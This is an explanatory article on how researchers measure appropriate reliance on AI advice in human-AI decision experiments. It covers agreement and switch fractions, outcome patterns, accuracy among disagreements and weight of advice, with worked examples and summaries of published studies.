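# Measuring appropriate reliance in human-AI decision experiments

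## How a human-AI decision experiment works and what it records

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers study it in human-AI decision experiments, where a person works through a series of cases, sees an AI recommendation for each, and makes the final decision. Because the researchers know the right answer to every case, they can count how often the person followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. Most of these experiments are meant to help designers learn which presentation formats help people tell good advice from bad. The formats include a bare recommendation, a recommendation with a confidence score or an explanation, and several opinions side by side.

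The hope behind such systems is that a person and an AI make different mistakes and can catch each other's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, write this as a condition on three accuracies:

P(person with AI) > max(P(person alone), P(AI alone))

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. People can't achieve it by accepting every recommendation, which only reproduces the AI's result, or by ignoring every recommendation, which leaves them at their unaided level. They have to follow recommendations selectively, and this seems to be hard. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Researchers also define "appropriate reliance" differently. Schemmer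 and colleagues reserve the term for behaviour that achieves complementary performance, while Mishra and colleagues use it for the share of final answers that are correct.

### The task, the advice and the payment

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues has a fairly typical design. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with photographs, technical data and a verdict that the researchers had generated beforehand with the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers without seeing the AI's verdicts or the sales platform's own price ratings.

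Participants were randomly assigned to four groups of 60, and each group saw the model's verdict in a different format. The first saw only the verdict. The second also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone, the third saw the verdict with a written explanation, and the fourth saw everything. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the format, because the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same approach with five groups, one of which gets no AI, to measure directly how people do unaided.

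Researchers also decide how often the AI errs. Mishra and colleagues chose their listings so that the advice was right for 75% of them. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their classifier was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that its advice was right for only 8 of the 16 that each person saw. At the classifier's normal error rate, each participant would have seen about two wrong recommendations, too few to learn much about how people treat wrong advice. Some researchers simulate the advice instead of using a working model. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found simulated advice in 7 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

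Payment should give participants a reason to care about being right, but practice varies. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50 for a median of 17 minutes, so a participant who accepted every verdict unread earned as much as a careful one, although each listing stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. Schemmer and colleagues paid a base of 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for every correct decision. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, participants earned $6 for taking part and could win another $6 on one decision. The experimenters drew that decision at random after 160 rounds, so any decision could affect the payment.

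The participants are mostly laypeople. Raees and Papangelis classify the participants as novices in 20 of their 22 studies, and about half of the 22 list the participants' lack of expertise or stake in the task as a limitation. A format that helps an online worker judge hotel reviews may not help a radiologist, and few of these experiments can show whether it does.

### Asking for an answer before the advice, or only with it

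Mishra and colleagues showed the listing and the advice together and recorded one decision, which is a concurrent design. In a sequential design, the person answers once before seeing the advice and once after. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the concurrent design "AI-first" and the sequential design "human-first". *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, uses sequential trials. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation and, to show that they have read it, pick out the features that the AI highlighted. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again.

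A concurrent design records whether each final answer matches the advice and whether it is correct, which is enough for some firm conclusions. In the used-car experiment, people followed right advice in 67.8% of cases with the bare verdict and 77.4% with the richest format. They overrode wrong advice in 43.8% of cases with the bare verdict and 35.4% with the richest format. People with the richest format therefore followed both right and wrong advice more often, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that it helped them tell the two apart. Final answers were still correct more often with the richest format (66.9% against 61.8%), because the AI was right in 75% of cases and following it more often raised accuracy. Both figures are below the AI's own accuracy, so neither format achieved complementary performance, however accurate the participants would have been alone.

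The researchers cannot tell how well participants could have done alone, because no group worked without the AI and nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's. When a participant and the AI both called a price too high, the researchers also cannot tell whether the AI persuaded the participant or the participant already thought so.

In a sequential design, participants answer each case once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The share of first answers that are correct gives the person's unaided accuracy, and comparing the two answers in each case shows whether the person changed their answer after seeing the advice. The first answer makes the session longer, and committing to it may change how people treat the advice. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found this effect with brain teasers. Most researchers in this area still collect a first answer. Of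 the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one, with some papers reporting both. That proportion probably overstates how common the sequential design is among human-AI experiments in general, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and several of the metrics that qualified a study for inclusion require a first answer.

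### Advice from people, and trouble with autopilots

Psychologists developed the sequential design before AI advice existed, to study how people use other people's opinions. In their judge-advisor system, the judge is responsible for the decision, and the advisor supplies an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. Later researchers usually credit the system to Janet Sniezek and her colleagues, particularly to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In a common version, the judge estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees the advisor's estimate and may revise their own. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this research was mainly about how readily people accept advice, and less about whether they accept the right advice.

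That concern came from research on automation in cockpits, control rooms and factories. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two mistakes that operators make. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because an alarm has gone off falsely too often. Lee and See (2004) give examples of both in *Trust in Automation*. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after a fault in the navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

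Experiments on AI advice record a participant's first answer before showing the advice, as in the judge-advisor system. Like automation research, they distinguish two opposite errors, now usually called over-reliance and under-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to language models, with the example of a programmer who accepts generated code that contains security holes.

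### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Lee and See also wrote that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", a distinction that underlies nearly all later measurement. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because other factors, such as self-confidence and workload, also affect what people do. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject one particular suggestion.

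Researchers measure trust by questionnaire, with items such as "I think I can trust the AI", and reliance by what people decide. Trust ratings can differ without any difference in reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports the opposite preference. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Because a donation has no right answer, this experiment can show only whether advice changes decisions, not whether it improves them. Higher trust ratings for a presentation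 format therefore do not show that the format changed people's decisions or improved them.

### The eight patterns

For each case, a sequential experiment records whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) write each combination as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They used the scheme on experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis.

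| Code | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | wrong | right | right | switched to right advice |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | kept a wrong answer against right advice |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | switched to wrong advice |
| 111 | right | right | right | kept a right answer that the AI confirmed |
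| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | kept a wrong answer that the AI confirmed |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | left a right answer that the AI confirmed |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | left a wrong answer that the AI confirmed |

The descriptions in the last column hold for tasks with two options, where there is only one wrong answer. With three or more options, a person and an AI can give different wrong answers, so a 000 may include a switch from one wrong answer to another that the code doesn't show.

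In the top four rows, the person and the AI initially disagree, so the person must choose between their own answer and the AI's. A switch to the AI's answer (011 or 100) is the clearest evidence of the AI's influence that this design can provide, although the person may occasionally have changed their mind independently. In 010 and 101, the person kept their first answer despite the AI's advice. Cabitza and colleagues call 100 misuse and 010 disuse, using older terms from automation research.

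In patterns 111 and 000, the person keeps an answer that the AI also gave, so the answers don't show whether the advice played any part. In the remaining two, 110 and 001, the person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word for this, and they exclude all four confirmation patterns from their measure.

Other researchers also count cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer, so a 000 counts as over-reliance and a 111 as appropriate reliance. But the person in the 000 case would have been wrong without any AI, so it is hard to blame the advice. Cabitza and colleagues count a 111 as appropriate reliance if the person's confidence rose after the advice, and a 000 if it fell, because advice can have an effect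 without changing the decision. They also have a practical reason to use these cases. In their medical experiments the AI contradicted the first diagnosis only 27% of the time, so dropping every confirmation would discard nearly three quarters of the data. But a rise in confidence is weak evidence of good judgement, since people may well feel surer whenever somebody agrees with them, even when both are wrong. The person has to tell right advice from wrong only when the AI disagrees with them.

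### A worked example with two formats

An invented data set lets us compute every metric on the same behaviour. Suppose people judge 100 two-option cases in a sequential design, and the AI is right in 70 of them. In those 70 cases, people's first answers are right in 50 and wrong in 20. In the 30 cases where the AI is wrong, their first answers are right in 20 and wrong in 10. People and the AI therefore each score 70% alone. They disagree in 40 cases, and the AI is right in half of these and people in the other half.

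One group sees the advice in format A and another in format B. Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic. The first is that both groups give the same initial answers. Real groups differ a little by chance; before any advice, the two groups of Schemmer and colleagues were right in 55.5% and 53.9% of cases. The second is that no one abandons an answer that the AI confirms. A pre-study with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) offers slight support for this. None of the students changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, and the researchers then left such advice out of the main experiment.

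With format A, people switch to the AI's answer in 8 of the 20 disagreements where the AI is right and in 2 of the 20 where it is wrong. With format B, they switch in 16 of the 20 where it is right and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong.

| Worked example: pattern (first answer, advice, final answer) | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| 111: right, right, right | 50 | 50 |
| 011: wrong, right, right | 8 | 16 |
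| 010: wrong, right, wrong | 12 | 4 |
| 101: right, wrong, right | 18 | 10 |
| 100: right, wrong, wrong | 2 | 10 |
| 000: wrong, wrong, wrong | 10 | 10 |
| 110 and 001 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 100 |
| Final answers that are right | 76 | 76 |

Both groups finish with 76 right answers (50 + 8 + 18 with format A, 50 + 16 + 10 with format B). This is complementary performance, because it is six points above what either the person or the AI achieves alone, but it is well short of the 90 they would have reached by choosing correctly in all 40 disagreements.

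If the researchers had used a concurrent design, which records only final answers, and people had behaved the same way, format A would show 58 cases in which the person followed right advice. The data would not show that in 50 of those cases the person had already chosen that answer before seeing the advice.

The two formats produced the same final accuracy, but people behaved very differently. Format A led people to correct 8 of their mistakes and make 2 new ones, while format B led them to correct 16 and make 10. A hospital that mainly wants to catch its doctors' errors might choose B, which leaves only 4 of the 20 correctable errors uncorrected. Schemmer and colleagues see a major ethical difference between a person who was wrong anyway and one who was right until an AI's advice changed their answer. Anyone who shares that view has grounds to choose A.

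## Agreement and switching: showing confidence against showing explanations

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up with the AI's answer. The agreement fraction does this for every case:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

The switch fraction covers only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice:

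switch fraction = first answers changed to the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

In the worked example, people initially agree with the AI in 60 of the 100 cases. With format A, they switch to the AI's answer in 10 of the 40 disagreements, so the switch fraction is 25% and final agreement is 70%. With format B, they switch in 26 of the 40, so the switch fraction is 65% and final agreement is 86%.

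An agreement fraction of 70% may sound like heavy reliance, but it would be 60% if everybody ignored the advice, because people and the AI gave the same answer in 60 cases before anyone saw any advice. The measure therefore mixes the influence of the advice with the overlap between two sets of answers. If people keep every answer that the AI confirms, the relation is exact:

agreement fraction = overlap + (1 − overlap) × switch fraction

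Overlap is the share of first answers that already match the advice. Agreement is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 for format A and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.86 for format B, so a difference of 40 percentage points in switching becomes 16 points in agreement. On an easier task, where people and the AI agree from the start in 80 of 100 cases, the same difference would become 8 points. The assumption that people keep answers the advice confirms is mild, because *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people abandoned a confirmed answer in only 0.68% of cases.

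Neither formula depends on whether the AI was right. Suppose 2 of the ten switches with format A had been to right advice and 8 to wrong advice, instead of the reverse. Agreement would still be 70% and switching 25%, but people would finish with 64 right answers instead of 76, fewer than the 70 they get alone.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach defined both measures in this form in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) and helped make them standard. Like many researchers at the time, they described them as measures of trust. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) lists agreement with the recommendation among the most common ways of measuring trust in such systems. In Lee and See's terms, though, both fractions measure reliance.

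In the first experiment, 1,994 online workers read descriptions of 40 real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one of the two people wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some groups learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. All groups saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which the researchers had fixed at 80%.

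Before that screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference. After the screen, the stated figure had a smaller effect.

When Yin and colleagues compared their ten groups pair by pair, they found five statistically significant differences in switching (too large to put down easily to chance) and none in agreement. Stated accuracy also explained about twice as much of the variation between people in switching (1.4%) as in agreement (0.7%). We would expect both results if overlap dilutes the agreement fraction.

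Their third experiment, with 1,042 people, set the model's accuracy in the first half of the session at 55%, 80% or 100%. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions. People who had seen a more accurate model followed it more often, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated at the start.

The predictions in the first experiment were identical in every group, so people could not use a higher stated figure to tell which ones were wrong. The extra switching is therefore not evidence of better judgement. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found that people doing a deception-detection task accepted the machine's predictions more often when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency.

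### A confidence score and an explanation

An AI's confidence score, unlike its stated accuracy, changes from case to case, so it could help people decide when to follow the AI. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, then tested whether an explanation would help in the same way.

Their participants predicted whether a person in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, each shown with how many out of 10 people with that attribute earned more than that. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they completed 40 more. In each, they made a prediction, saw the AI's information, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. They received $3, plus 5 cents for each right answer and minus 2 cents for each wrong one. When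 the participant and the model agreed, the software recorded the shared answer as final, so the equation above holds exactly for anyone who saw the model's prediction.

The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The sample therefore included many cases the model was unsure about, and the model's accuracy fell to 75%, from 84% on ordinary test data. Participants on their own were right in 65% of cases.

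The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model was right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction or delegated the decision without seeing it, and whether the model had the person's marital status as an input. The confidence score increased switching, but the other two factors had no detectable effect on it.

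In the second experiment, nine more people saw a local explanation, which explains a single prediction. It was a bar chart of how far each attribute had pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. Zhang and colleagues compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment. One had seen only the prediction, and the other had also seen the confidence score. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least this large if the formats had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

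| Measure | p | Result across the three formats |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | .028 | higher with the confidence score than with the explanation or the prediction alone |
| Agreement fraction | .537 | no significant difference |
| Accuracy of final answers | .457 | no significant difference |
| Switch fraction, by the model's confidence | < .001 | rises with the model's confidence when people see the score, and stays roughly flat with the other two formats |

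A designer would conclude from the switch fraction alone that the confidence score works and the explanation doesn't, but would find no reason in the agreement or accuracy results to prefer any of the three.

The last row supports a more useful conclusion than the first. In the first experiment, people who saw the score switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the score made little difference, though below 60% people seemed to switch slightly less often with it. An average over all cases shows only a general rise in compliance, which could be good or bad. The agreement fraction also showed the pattern when the researchers split it by confidence (p = .005). They had checked that the model's scores matched how often it was right, so the split shows that people followed the model more when it was more likely to be right, which Zhang and colleagues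 call trust calibration.

Although participants used the score sensibly, their final answers did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so few answers were left to correct. When its confidence was low, people did no better than the model, so rejecting its advice did not help. The score might have raised accuracy if participants had had information that the model lacked.

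The evidence against the explanation is weaker than it looks in the table. With nine people per format, only a large effect would have shown up, and the researchers recruited the explanation group separately rather than assigning people to it at random. They also point out that readers could have inferred the model's confidence by adding up the bars in the chart, but that people without training probably didn't know this. Marital status often appeared as the main reason for a prediction, and it looked just as sensible when the model was unsure as when it was confident.

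*Why not both?* (2023) looked at cases in which the person was unsure and the model was confident. People who saw only a confidence score for the case switched 60% of the time, and people who also saw how often the model was right when it made that kind of prediction switched 89% of the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. Adding the explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

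Spillner and colleagues found that explanations change switching. Their 283 participants predicted which university students would drop out, with advice that was right in 73% of cases. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw the importance of each item of data, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. People switched in 42.9% of disagreements overall, and significantly more often with text or a bar chart than with no explanation, so text would count as a success if the switch fraction were the only measure.

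Spillner and colleagues then separated the disagreements by whether the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 76.7% of cases when the advice was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong. The text had made them more willing to follow the AI but hardly any better at judging when to follow it. People with experience of AI switched less often and were better at telling good advice from bad, switching in 51.1% of cases when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. Comparisons between formats need some caution because the researchers added text and bar charts in a second round, in which a different model gave the advice. But the change of model can't explain the near-equal rates among people with no experience of AI, because both rates come from the same format.

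### Counting right answers among the disagreements

The first repair to the plain measures is to keep the restriction to disagreements and count right answers instead of switches. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, report this as "Accuracy-wid", for accuracy with initial disagreement:

accuracy with initial disagreement = right final answers among the disagreements / all disagreements

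He and colleagues used it in an experiment on overconfidence. The 249 participants answered difficult logic questions with four options each, first alone and then with the AI's advice. They completed two batches of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each. After each batch, they estimated how many they had got right. Between the batches, about half took a short tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. The researchers then looked separately at those who had underestimated their score on the first batch and those who had overestimated it.

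| Before and after the tutorial | 37 people who had underestimated themselves | 50 people who had overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 68% → 70% | 60% → 57% |
| Switch fraction | 47% → 48% | 31% → 36% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 68% → 44% | 27% → 41% |

The tutorial appears to have had no effect on agreement or switching in either group. The last row shows that people who had underestimated themselves kept switching about as often as before, but at the wrong times. The others improved, though the change (p = .013) narrowly missed the threshold of .0125, which the researchers had made stricter because they were testing several hypotheses.

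The tutorial may not have caused these changes. People who did better or worse than they expected on the first six questions were probably affected by luck, which tends not to last, so both groups would tend to move towards the average on the next six even without a tutorial. He and colleagues compared second-batch results across all participants, with and without the tutorial, and found no significant effect. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the passages that had weighed most in the model's answer, and these had no significant effect on any of the measures. Whatever caused the changes, the table still illustrates what agreement and switching can miss.

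In the worked example, accuracy with initial disagreement is 65% (26 of 40) in both formats. With format A, people are right in 8 disagreements because they switched and in 18 because they didn't. With format B, the numbers are 16 and 10. The equal totals show that format B's much higher switch fraction doesn't make it much better or much worse, but they hide the difference between a format that leaves people's errors in place and one that creates new errors. The measure also adds little to plain accuracy here. The 50 cases in which the person and the AI were both right and the 10 in which both were wrong are the same in each format, so leaving them out magnifies any difference between the formats but can't change which is more accurate.

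A high score also doesn't prove good judgement. In the worked example, the AI is right in half of the 40 disagreements, so a person would score 50% by always switching or by never switching. If the AI were right in 32 of the 40, a person who always switched would score 80% without judging any of the answers. On questions with more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, so even someone who always picked the better of the two could score below 100%.

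### When there is no right answer

Raees and Papangelis call agreement and switching measures of "mere reliance", and neither can show whether reliance was appropriate. But they can directly answer other questions, such as how strongly a format influences people or whether people give in to pressure to conform, which *More Isn't Always Better* studies with several AI advisers at once. Neither requires ground truth, so a hospital could calculate them as soon as it introduced a diagnostic system, before it knew which diagnoses were correct. Agreement also doesn't require people to answer before seeing the advice. In two-option tasks, researchers can combine agreement with the accuracy of the AI and of the final answers to work out how often people followed right and wrong advice.

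Some tasks have no agreed right answer. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 online workers classified news items as left, centre or right. They then saw a language model's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, and classified the item again. The researchers used the political rating of each item's publisher as the standard of comparison, though they do not treat it as objective truth.

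| Final or changed answers | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 68.3% | 75.3% | .17 |
| Switch fraction | 15% (10 of 68) | 42% (32 of 76) | .004 |

The two measures again lead to different conclusions, in this experiment because the groups differed by chance in how often they agreed with the AI at the start. Before seeing any advice, people in the brief group matched the AI's label in 63.4% of cases, against 59.1% in the detailed group. Agreement then rose by about 5 points with the brief explanation and by 16 with the detailed one. When the researchers adjusted for initial agreement and other differences, the gap in final agreement became significant too (p = .012). Researchers who have participants' first answers should therefore at least report this initial overlap next to agreement.

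The model's label differed between the two formats for 8 of the 60 articles. When the researchers left these articles out, people still changed their answers more often with the detailed explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain because people changed only 51 answers in the whole experiment.

Detailed explanations seem to have persuaded people about equally often whether the AI's label matched the publisher's rating or contradicted it. When the label matched the rating, 12 answers changed to agree with the rating after a detailed explanation and 4 after a brief one. When the label contradicted the rating, 13 answers changed to disagree with the rating after a detailed explanation and 5 after a brief one. Whether any of these people relied on the AI too much depends on how far one accepts a publisher's reputation as the right answer for a single article.

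## Weight of advice: transparent and opaque models in house-price estimates

When people estimate a number, such as the price of a house, they can follow advice part of the way. Agreement and switching don't capture this, so researchers use weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

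A person who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who moves halfway to it scores 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, the average score over all disagreements is the switch fraction.

The measure comes from judge-advisor experiments on human advice, such as Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997) and Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004). Participants tended to stay close to their own first estimates. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) puts the usual average weight at 0.2 to 0.3, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts it at 0.30 to 0.35. Both ranges are too low for accuracy. If the adviser is a person picked at random, the judge should generally take the midpoint, a weight of 0.5, because the two people's errors partly cancel.

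Raees and Papangelis invert the ratio in the appendix to their review, dividing the distance to the advice by how far the person moved. In that form, someone who moves a quarter of the way to the advice scores 4 instead of 0.25, and someone who ignores the advice has no score because the denominator is zero. The error probably had little effect on the review, since only one of its 22 studies used the measure.

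### Two people who move the same distance

Suppose Ana and Ben both receive the advice "80", and the true value is 60.

| Worked example | First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 80 | 50 | 10/40 = 0.25 | 20 → 10 |
| Ben | 70 | 80 | 80 | 10/10 = 1 | 10 → 20 |

Both raise their estimates by 10, but Ben's weight is four times Ana's because he started closer to the advice. Ana halves her error, while Ben, despite his higher weight, doubles his. If the true value were 90, both would have reduced their errors by 10, and Ana would have reduced hers further by moving all the way to 80.

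With the true value in hand, a researcher can work out the weight that would have given a perfect answer:

best weight = (true value − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the true value is 60, the ideal weight of advice is 0.5 for Ana and −1 for Ben, who should have moved 10 away from the advice. If the true value is 90, the ideal weight is 1.25 for Ana and 2 for Ben. We therefore can't tell whether a weight of advice is too high or too low without knowing how good the advice was and where the person started.

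### Where the ratio goes wrong

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so researchers usually exclude those cases, even though such advice can affect people's confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes another measure, the "influence of advice", which uses the probabilities that people assign to all possible answers and so reflects changes in confidence as well as in the best guess.

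The ratio is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If Ben had started at 79 and finished at 82, his weight would be 3, although he changed his estimate by only 3. If he had finished at 77, it would be −2. A value above 1 means the person went past the advice, and a value below 0 means they moved away from it. A few such cases can shift an average substantially, so researchers limit their effect. Logg and colleagues Winsorized the weights, raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1.

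Trimming can itself create bias. Suppose the advice has no effect, but people's answers shift at random when they answer again. Half of them move a fifth of the way towards the advice, and half move the same distance away from it. Their average weight is correctly 0. Trimming raises the negative values to 0, which makes the average 0.1. Some researchers use absolute values in the formula, which counts every movement as movement towards the advice and makes the average 0.2.

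*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) checks how much such choices matter. In its experiment, 69 people played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They gave a first forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecast. The experimenters had written the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. They calculated the average weights under eight rules, with and without trimming, and with different minimum distances between first forecast and advice. The averages hardly changed, and even the one that changed most, for the human expert, stayed between 0.42 and 0.45.

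The choice of average mattered much more. Besides averaging the individual weights, the researchers used least squares to fit a single weight to all the forecasts. In this pooled weight, each case counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice. Ana's distance is four times Ben's, so she would count 16 times as much. The plain average of their weights is 0.63, but their pooled weight is 0.29.

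| Source shown to participants | Average of individual weights | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The human expert has the most influence by the plain average and enterprise AI has the most by the pooled weight, but neither ranking is reliable. The 95% intervals for the pooled weights overlap widely (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert), and none of the differences between the plain averages is significant. The sources also gave advice on different tasks, in the same order for everyone, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks. The pooled weights are all higher than the plain averages, which suggests that people moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their first forecast.

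### What an average can hide

An average weight of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone moves 40% of the way. It could equally come from one in which 60% of people ignore the advice and 40% copy it. Himmelstein and Budescu found something closer to the second pattern when they analysed three earlier sets of experiments again. The weights clustered at 0 and at 1, with the rest spread between. The average therefore has two parts:

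average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise

Their dual-hurdle model first estimates how likely a person is to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then how far those who compromise move towards it. Each step has its own predictors, so a researcher can find out whether a presentation format makes more people copy the advice or makes those who compromise move further. A designer would want to know which, because someone who copies a figure may have stopped thinking about the case, whereas someone who compromises still gives their own estimate at least some weight.

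One of the data sets came from an experiment by Schultze and colleagues (2015), in which people estimated distances between European capitals. They gave little weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. With close advice, the low average weight came mainly from people who didn't revise at all. They may have thought such a small change wasn't worth the trouble, so the low weight doesn't necessarily mean they distrusted the adviser.

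### Apartment prices with a clear or an opaque model

Researchers who build interpretable models hope that people will use a model better if they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model.

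The researchers compared four presentation formats. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its full calculation (a transparent model) or only its prediction (an opaque one). The transparent two-feature model could be worked out by hand: it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Every participant saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' predictions were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any differences in behaviour on these apartments had to come from the presentation.

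In the first experiment, 1,250 people used one of the four formats or worked without a model. They practiced on ten apartments, with feedback on the real prices, and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere.

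The last two apartments had odd layouts, and the models seriously overestimated their prices because they assigned a high value to each bathroom. One, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model estimated $1.19 million. The other, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the same model estimated about $1.5 million.

These experiments allow three measures of how people use numerical advice:

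- simulation error: the distance between the model's prediction and the person's guess of it
- deviation: the distance between the model's prediction and the person's own final estimate
- price error: the distance between the true price and the person's final estimate

Simulation error was lowest with the clear two-feature model in both experiments (p < .001), so participants understood how it worked, but they didn't follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates deviated about as far from the predictions of the clear two-feature model as from those of the opaque eight-feature one (p = .5 and p = .63). This was true even in the first experiment, where participants expressed more confidence in the clear model's predictions than in the opaque model's.

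Participants would have done better on those ten apartments if they had relied more on the model. People with any of the models had smaller price errors than people without one, but larger errors than the model alone. The transparent eight-feature model, which put the most information on the screen, produced the worst results of the four formats on all three measures, though the researchers had not planned to test this.

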